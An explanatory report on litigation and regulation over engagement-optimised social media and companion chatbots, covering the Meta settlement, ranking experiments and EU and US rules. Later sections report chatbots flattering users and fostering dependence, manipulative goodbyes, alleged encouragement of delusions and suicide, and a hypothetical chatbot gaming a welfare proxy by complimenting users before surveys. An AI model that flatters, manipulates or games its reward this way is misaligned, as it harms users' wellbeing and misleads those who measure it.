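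Design is hard to separate from content because people scroll for hours only when the posts interest them. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing the national litigation, ruled in November 2023 that Section 230 barred families from suing over the lack of time limits and night-time blocks, and over algorithms that promote addictive use. She let them sue over other features, such as weak parental controls. She later dismissed some of the states' claims, but held that Meta's alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception" fell readily within the states' consumer laws, according to the order published by FindLaw. State courts don't have to follow her reading of Section 230.

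### The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts

A state court in Los Angeles delivered the first verdict on addictive design on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. According to Scientific American, TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, and lawyers for the remaining defendants, Meta and YouTube, argued that their platforms were safe for most young users.

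After nine days of deliberation, jurors found Meta and Google negligent in how they designed or ran their platforms. Audacy reported that the jurors also found that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming the plaintiff and that both had acted with malice. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

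Six million dollars is trivial to either company, but the case matters because it was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what thousands of similar claims might be worth. In June, the trial court rejected both companies' attempts to undo the verdict, as So (2026) reported in *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*. Meta and YouTube appealed in July.

In the same week, a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta in a case about child sexual exploitation, brought under the state's consumer protection law. State investigators had posed as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received, along with Meta's response, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. This verdict is much weaker evidence about engagement optimisation than the one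 in Los Angeles, because an app could expose children to predators without holding anyone's attention for long.

In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and adopt new safety measures. The campaign group EPIC put the whole judgment at nearly $1 billion, which suggests that the $567 million came on top of the jury's award. New Mexico has also won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a separate data privacy case.

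### What Meta's documents contained

The states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. In her opening statement, California's lawyer, Megan O'Neill, cited a 2016 email that gave "teen time spent" as the "overall company goal" for Instagram. She also cited an internal study, "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones", which she said concluded that people who start using the platforms earlier are more likely to stay and to generate revenue.

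The email is good evidence that Meta treated teenagers' time as a target in 2016. It doesn't show whether the target still applied ten years later or which features staff chose because of it. The retention study shows that Meta had a financial reason to want very young users. But it doesn't prove that joining early makes people stay, because those who join early may already be keener on social media.

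Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental health. He told the court that Meta earns nothing from people who put the product down (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). He also testified that internal surveys had found young users having harmful experiences much more often than Meta publicly acknowledged. These included bullying and self-harm material, which a platform might fail to remove for reasons unrelated to engagement.

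The best-known document about harm is a leaked 2019 slide that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021. "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls," Facebook researchers wrote on it. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 other issues, including loneliness, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The figure is based on what girls believed about the app's effect on them, so it gives a company reason to investigate but doesn't measure the effect.

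Meta called the states' claims unsubstantiated and pointed to its privacy settings for teenagers and a timer that reminds them to close Instagram after an hour. The states questioned Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about an earlier feature, "Take a Break", which also nudged teenagers to stop. They accused him of promoting it publicly even though few teenagers used it, according to *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (Ruwitch, 2026). Mosseri defended the company's record. The two sides settled in the second week of a trial expected to last about six weeks, before Zuckerberg had testified or Meta could present its full defence.

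### The settlement's design terms

Meta settled on 26 August with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate deal worth $1 billion, and New Mexico and Florida joined neither deal. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the main agreement within hours, after pressing lawyers on the details at a hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Many other reports that day described the agreement as awaiting court approval.

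The table gives the main terms for users under 18, based on the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and PPC Land's (2026) close reading of the agreement.

| Feature | Terms for teenagers | If rivals adopt similar limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour per app, two hours in total |
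| Night | No access from midnight to 6am | No access from 10pm to 7am |
| Notifications | Off from 10pm to 7am and during school hours | No change |
| Breaks | Pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day | No change |
| Feed | Option to see only accounts they follow, newest posts first | No change |
| Autoplay | An easily found off switch, which parents can enforce | No change |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | No change |
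| Filters | None that imitate cosmetic surgery | No change |

Only a parent can loosen the two-hour daily limit or the night-time block. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the daily limit. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the chronological option, and about two months longer for most of the other changes. An independent auditor will check how well the changes work.

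The ranked feed stays on unless a teenager or parent switches it off. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, argues that leaving "attention-maximizing feeds on by default" puts the burden on families, and cites internal Meta data showing that few young people use optional safety tools. The agreement partly addresses this by requiring Meta to offer teenagers the choice every 90 days, without favouring either answer. Still, the terms do more to limit how long the ranking can affect a teenager each day than to change what it is designed to achieve.

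New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, objected that Meta's settlement left out child protections his state had already won at trial, according to Fortune's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026).

### Why Meta holds back 30% of the money

Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion, mostly in yearly instalments over a decade. Even at the higher figure, the average annual payment is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, argues that a penalty of this size leaves the business model intact, so Meta can remove like counts and still have the incentive that led it to build them.

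Meta will pay the remaining $5 billion, about 30% of the regular payments, only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap all accept similar time limits and age checks, through an agreement, a law or audited voluntary measures. The richer competitors must also pay. Ortutay and Chan reported that YouTube and TikTok would split a sum equal to the one Meta is holding back, while News From The States reported that each would owe about $5.3 billion. According to PPC Land, the text requires every named rival with annual profits above $10 billion to match a state's held-back payments, which supports the second version. If the conditions aren't met within ten years, Meta keeps the money.

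Meta justifies the clause by saying that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another" (*Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, 2026). This fits Ichihashi and Kim's model, in which companies competing for scarce attention can all be better off if they agree to make their products less addictive. But the clause also protects Meta from losing teenagers to its rivals, and gives states a large reward for pursuing those rivals. Daphne Keller, who writes on internet law, calls it a "bounty" and has found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors (Keller, 2026, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*).

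TikTok settled with Alabama a month later. It will pay $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments weak compared with Meta's.

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. Its decision to settle is poor evidence that it would have lost, because even a 5% chance of a $400 billion penalty would have an expected cost of $20 billion, more than the settlement. Meta said in a court filing that the states' calculations implied penalties of up to $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that figure unlikely if not impossible. Private individuals and school districts can continue their own cases against the company.

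### The cases against chatbot companies

Section 230 covers material supplied by someone else, so it is an awkward defence for a company whose own chatbot writes the words. The first major case tested a First Amendment defence instead. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem like real people and make children dependent on them.

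Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed, writing that she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling decided only that Garcia could try to prove her allegations. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle her case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. No jury ruled on what caused the boy's death. Character.AI's later bankruptcy will have complicated any remaining private claims, since a Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company.

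The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that the company designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence and released it without adequate safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that he had been at risk for years beforehand and had got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had suggested more than 100 times that he seek help. Both accounts could be partly true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still keep someone talking to it instead of to their family. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths.

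Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

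Not all of these allegations concern engagement. Bad medical advice could come from a model's factual errors, and a failure to discourage violence could come from a weak safety filter. Claims that ChatGPT fed delusions are closer to the critics' argument, because a chatbot trained on users' approval may learn to agree with whatever they believe. To link the harm to OpenAI's incentive to increase use, the states would need records showing that the company chose a more agreeable model because it raised use. The employees' account of GPT-4o's release suggests it did, but they gave that account to reporters, not under oath.

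### Have the verdicts outrun the science?

Several news reports compared the social media cases with the tobacco litigation of the 1990s. By then, decades of research had established that smokers were many times more likely than non-smokers to get lung cancer. There is no comparable evidence of harm from social media. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a review by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. The main diagnostic manuals don't recognise social media addiction, although Kaley's case depended on her having become addicted.

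This objection is a strong reason not to treat the Los Angeles verdict as a scientific result, but a weaker reason to reject the verdict itself. An app could harm some teenagers and help as many others, leaving the average unchanged, and someone it had harmed could still deserve to win. The companies also control much of the data needed to measure the effects, so a court that waited for certainty would reward them for not investigating those effects.

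Critics also worry about free speech. Keller argues that the First Amendment bars many of the laws and legal claims that states have tried to use, and that private settlements let states obtain similar results without giving internet users a chance to object. The Meta agreement supports her argument, since it includes the default time limits and night-time blocks that Gonzalez Rogers had said families couldn't sue over. The agreement also affects adults, because if Meta hasn't assessed someone's age within 14 days of their opening an account, it must treat them as a teenager.

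Courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects ranking by engagement. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in its feed as expression, but it explicitly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. A company that says its ranking just gives people what they click on may therefore find it harder to claim that the ranking expresses the company's views.

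### What a jury can establish about cause

In California, nine of 12 jurors can decide a civil case. Kaley's jury had to decide whether each company's negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in harming her. The state's standard instructions define a "substantial factor" as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than trivial, but it needn't be the only cause or the largest. The jury could therefore have accepted that she had other serious problems and still found against both companies.

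The jurors found that the companies had contributed to the depression and anxiety of one woman, whose case the court had selected from thousands. They didn't have to decide whether social media had damaged her ability to concentrate. They heard far more about her life than a survey would record, but they couldn't compare her with an otherwise identical person who had used a chronological feed.

In a consumer protection case, a state may not need to prove that anyone became ill. A company that hides a risk can break the law even if the risk turns out to be small, so a finding of deception is better evidence of the company's dishonesty than of its product's effects.

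The appeals are unlikely to settle whether the platforms caused harm, because appeal courts mostly review legal rulings and don't weigh the evidence again. If California's courts overturned the Los Angeles verdict because of Section 230, Kaley would lose her damages even if Instagram and YouTube had harmed her as the jury found.

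## What happens when the metric, the design or the law changes?

If the pursuit of engagement causes harm, the harm should shrink when a company ranks posts by something else or removes a feature that prolongs use. A law that forces either change should have the same effect. Companies have run many tests of both changes, usually to improve their business. Most of these laws are too new to have produced results.

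### Ranking by quality and by survey answers

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected the experience of 18 specialists, most of them from seven large platforms. The specialists agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. Most platforms also use quality scores, which rate a post the same way for every viewer, for example by estimating how likely it is to be clickbait. The specialists generally believed that many of these scores increase long-term retention, even though they often push down posts that get many clicks.

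In an experiment, Facebook removed some quality scores from the feeds of a random group of users. The scores for clickbait and for sites that exist mainly to show ads made the most difference. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than users who still had the scores.

YouTube saw the same pattern when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, before the rise that YouTube later publicised. When Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately gave some people worse results, they put more effort into rewording their searches but gradually came back less often. A company that counted only searches could have mistaken the worse results for an improvement.

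Short tests miss these effects because people leave slowly. Suppose a million people each spend 30 minutes a day on an app, and 3% of those remaining leave every month. Removing clickbait cuts the average to 29.4 minutes, but then only 2.5% leave each month. If nobody new joins, total daily use changes like this:

| Time since the change | Clickbait kept | Clickbait removed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 million minutes | 29.4 million minutes |
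| 1 month | 29.1 million | 28.7 million |
| 4 months | 26.6 million | 26.6 million |
| 12 months | 20.8 million | 21.7 million |

A two-week A/B test would show a loss of nearly 2%, so a company that relied on it would keep the clickbait and be worse off within a year. Some of the conflict between profit and users' interests comes from judging changes too soon. Facebook's and YouTube's results are good evidence against the critics' strongest claim, that the two always conflict.

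Such reversals seem to be uncommon, though. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that a change rarely moves a measure in one direction in the short run and the other in the long run. Netflix reviewed 200 A/B tests and found that in 95% of them it would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. The experts thought that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they are more interesting, but named content quality as one of the few areas where they are more common.

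The rarity of reversals doesn't show that engagement usually serves users, because these tests compare short-term business measures with long-term ones, and a feature that exploited a lasting weakness would raise both. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saving items and exploring them in depth were associated with higher retention, while the amount of shallow browsing was often a misleading guide. Retention is also a form of engagement, so a company that acted on this finding would still be optimising for engagement, but more skilfully.

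Ranking posts by survey answers is a bigger change. Five of the seven platforms at the first workshop were already asking users about individual posts, and several had trained models to predict the answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

But the predictions are poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. Former Facebook employees say the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.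 Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

Showing that a new metric improves people's lives is harder still. Changes to ranking have typically moved broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being between people with the new ranking and people who had gone without it for six months.

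That result counts against the idea that the choice of metric has a large effect on the average user. However, the new measure still consisted of likes, comments and shares, so Facebook was comparing one kind of engagement with another. Changing one person's feed also does little to change their friends' feeds or what people post. The average could also hide larger effects on some users, such as people with eating disorders whose feeds fill up with diet videos.

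### Scoring AI by users' welfare

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose that AI companies measure welfare itself, covering physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. A company would combine surveys with records of behaviour to estimate how people's lives differed from what they would have been without the product. It would then weigh that difference against the resources, risks and lost opportunities involved, much as an investor calculates a return.

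Under this proposal, a gain in one area couldn't offset a serious loss in another. Suppose a companion chatbot raises its users' emotional score by 6 points but lowers their relational score by 4. The average rises by 1 point, but the chatbot would fail if no score were allowed to fall by more than 2. This rule could catch a chatbot that comforts people but takes the place of their friends, even though it would count as a success if judged by engagement.

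The proposal is untested, and Ruan and colleagues say it isn't ready to serve as an automatic reward for training AI. Unlike engagement, welfare is slow and expensive to measure. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 in each for an effect of 0.01. All of them would have to answer the survey. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year and could hardly survey that many people for each one.

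Training a chatbot on welfare would be even harder. A reward model scores a single reply, but a friendship may fade over months, and any of several thousand replies could have contributed. The company would need a faster proxy for welfare, and the chatbot could learn to raise the proxy without improving welfare. If the proxy were users' reported happiness, for example, the chatbot might learn to compliment them just before the survey appeared. Welfare scores therefore look more useful for checking a finished product than for training one. Even then, someone has to decide how much a user who has become lonelier but calmer has gained or lost overall.

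### Notifications, time limits and friction

In one of the longest tests of notifications, Facebook sent some users only the notifications it judged relevant and compared these users with a control group for more than a year. According to Sigerson and colleagues, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. Perhaps people started paying attention to notifications again once most of them were worth reading. The change probably suited both Facebook and its users, but not critics who want people to spend less time on their phones.

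Companies can also gain for a long time by adding prompts. In an experiment that lasted over a year, Pinterest tested badges, the markers on an app's icon that signal something new. The number of daily users rose by 7% at first, and the gain later shrank to 2.5% but didn't disappear.

The timing of notifications matters too. In the experiment by Fitz and colleagues, one group received notifications in three batches a day instead of losing them altogether. That group reported being more attentive, more productive and in a better mood than people whose notifications arrived as usual. These were self-reports over two weeks, but they suggest people can keep most of the benefit of notifications with fewer interruptions.

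Time limits do little if people can dismiss them. TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after teenagers had used the app for 60 minutes, according to documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company that NPR reported in 2024. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, limits that adult volunteers set for themselves cut use by much more, 16%. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but most of the adults couldn't remove a limit the moment they reached it, which probably explains part of the difference.

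A short delay may stop some people from opening a distracting app. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 users of one sec, an app that makes people wait briefly when they open a distracting app and then lets them turn back. They turned back 36% of the time, and by the sixth week they were trying to open those apps 37% less often than in the first. The users had chosen to install one sec and there was no control group, so some might have cut down anyway.

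The effect of an optional tool also depends on whether it is on by default. According to an internal Meta document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Even a widely used setting may achieve little. Instagram found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being.

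Together, these tests support part of the critics' case. Companies can raise use by making an app easier to open and harder to stop using, and people use it less when something gets in the way. The evidence that using it less improves their lives is much weaker.

### Less flattering and less human-like chatbots

Ruan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) assigned people to use chatbots with different levels of sycophancy for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person social interactions and more likely to return to the chatbot. This supports the critics more directly than most chatbot research, because the same design choice produced both a commercial benefit and a social harm. However, lower satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean people saw less of their friends.

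Making a chatbot less human-like has had more limited effects. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, colder versions left people less interested in AI companionship than warmer ones did, but no less lonely.

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. TikTok's result suggests that a reminder users can dismiss with a tap will have little effect. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human have a different weakness, because many attached users already know this, as ELIZA's users did.

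Changing a companion can also hurt people already attached to it, as the reactions to changes in Replika and the loss of GPT-4o showed. Ruan and colleagues cite researchers who say that, for heavily dependent users, an update may resemble "losing a loved one". They also cite a New York Times report about a woman whose ChatGPT companion lost its memories of her every 30,000 words, or about once a week. She grieved each time as if after a breakup.

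Such accounts can't show how common this distress is or how long it lasts. But they mean that a trial of a stricter design should look at new and existing users separately, since the same change could protect new users and upset existing ones. Before Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, it limited them to two hours a day and lowered the limit over several weeks. That may have made the loss easier, but finding out would have required comparing them with teenagers who lost access all at once.

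### The EU's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has brought three cases over feeds and related features in 2026. All rely on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do this for infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night.

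In July 2026 the European Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Meta. The changes it wanted included turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making recommendations "less engagement-oriented" (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

The third case, announced on 6 November, comes closest to challenging the engagement metric itself. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's feed responds to a user's interest in sadness or body image by showing more and more of the same. Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The regulators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because they believed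 the harm came from repetition. They also found that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of how long they watch. This would change the metric itself, but TikTok might struggle to get enough answers. On most platforms, only a few per cent of people use the controls that affect ranking, though one platform increased participation as much as tenfold by improving the controls or making them more prominent.

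All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable. As in the American consumer protection cases, even a final decision would be better evidence of a company's conduct than of its products' effects.

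TikTok may have better evidence of its own. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that the company made some changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from about 10% of its users. Comparing that group with everyone else could show what the changes achieved. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. His death shows why withholding a safety feature to measure its effect is ethically harder to justify than an ordinary A/B test, though it can't establish whether the changes would have helped him.

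### New rules for feeds and companion chatbots

Some newer laws and proposals set specific rules for products. The table gives the parts most relevant to engagement.

| Rule | Main requirement | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act, proposed September 2026 | Platforms may not rely solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children | The metric |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, proposed November 2026 | Users can switch off features that encourage compulsive use | Design |
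| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots need a procedure for suicidal thoughts, and must remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Content and design |
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Companion chatbots need a procedure for suicidal thoughts, and must tell users at the start and at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human | Content and design |
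| China's draft rules on human-like AI, December 2025 | Chatbots must suggest a break after two hours and let users leave easily, and companies may not make dependence a design goal | Design and the company's aims |

The two EU proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The effect of the KIDS Act could depend heavily on the word "solely". Most large platforms already mix quality scores or survey answers into their ranking, so a loose reading of that word might require little change. The European Parliament had asked for more, calling for a complete ban on engagement-based recommendations for minors (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

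The Digital Fairness Act would cover adults as well. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it would also treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then more easily protect someone who scrolls for three hours and buys nothing. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Digital Fairness Act* that the off switch would apply to features that companies design to encourage compulsive use and to those they could reasonably foresee having that effect. Regulators therefore wouldn't always have to prove what a company intended.

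The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, it rejected the idea partly because the requirement might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, and fears that companies will make the switch as tiresome as cookie banners. Meta's figures on like counts support her concern about defaults. The Commission's position is also hard to reconcile with its case against Meta, where it asked for autoplay and infinite scroll to be off by default.

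The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and its rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

The American chatbot laws are already in force, but they require companies to do little about engagement. The reminders they require appear after three hours of continuous conversation. Character.AI's users reportedly averaged about two hours a day, so many fairly heavy users would never see one. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. From July 2027 companies will have to report how often they refer users to crisis services,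 but those figures won't show whether users have become less dependent.

China's draft comes closer to the critics' argument because it addresses a company's aims. It would also have restricted the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found, by requiring a chatbot to stop when a user asked to leave. The ban on designing for dependence would be harder to enforce. A regulator would need internal targets or test results like those disclosed in American lawsuits, and a company that maximised retention could say that dependence was never its goal.

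None of these rules changes how companies earn their money. An advertising-funded app that lets people turn off autoplay still earns more when they leave it on, so its owner has a reason to make the setting hard to find. Large fines can offset that incentive, but only if regulators can detect the practice.

The new rules could still provide the evidence that voluntary experiments have not. Researchers could compare teenagers just under 18 with those who have just turned 18, since the two groups differ little except in which rules apply to them. Meta's American settlement will create this age cutoff over the next few months. If the younger group concentrated better or saw more of their friends, that would be good evidence that the restrictions helped. Someone would have to start measuring concentration and time spent with friends before the restrictions take effect.
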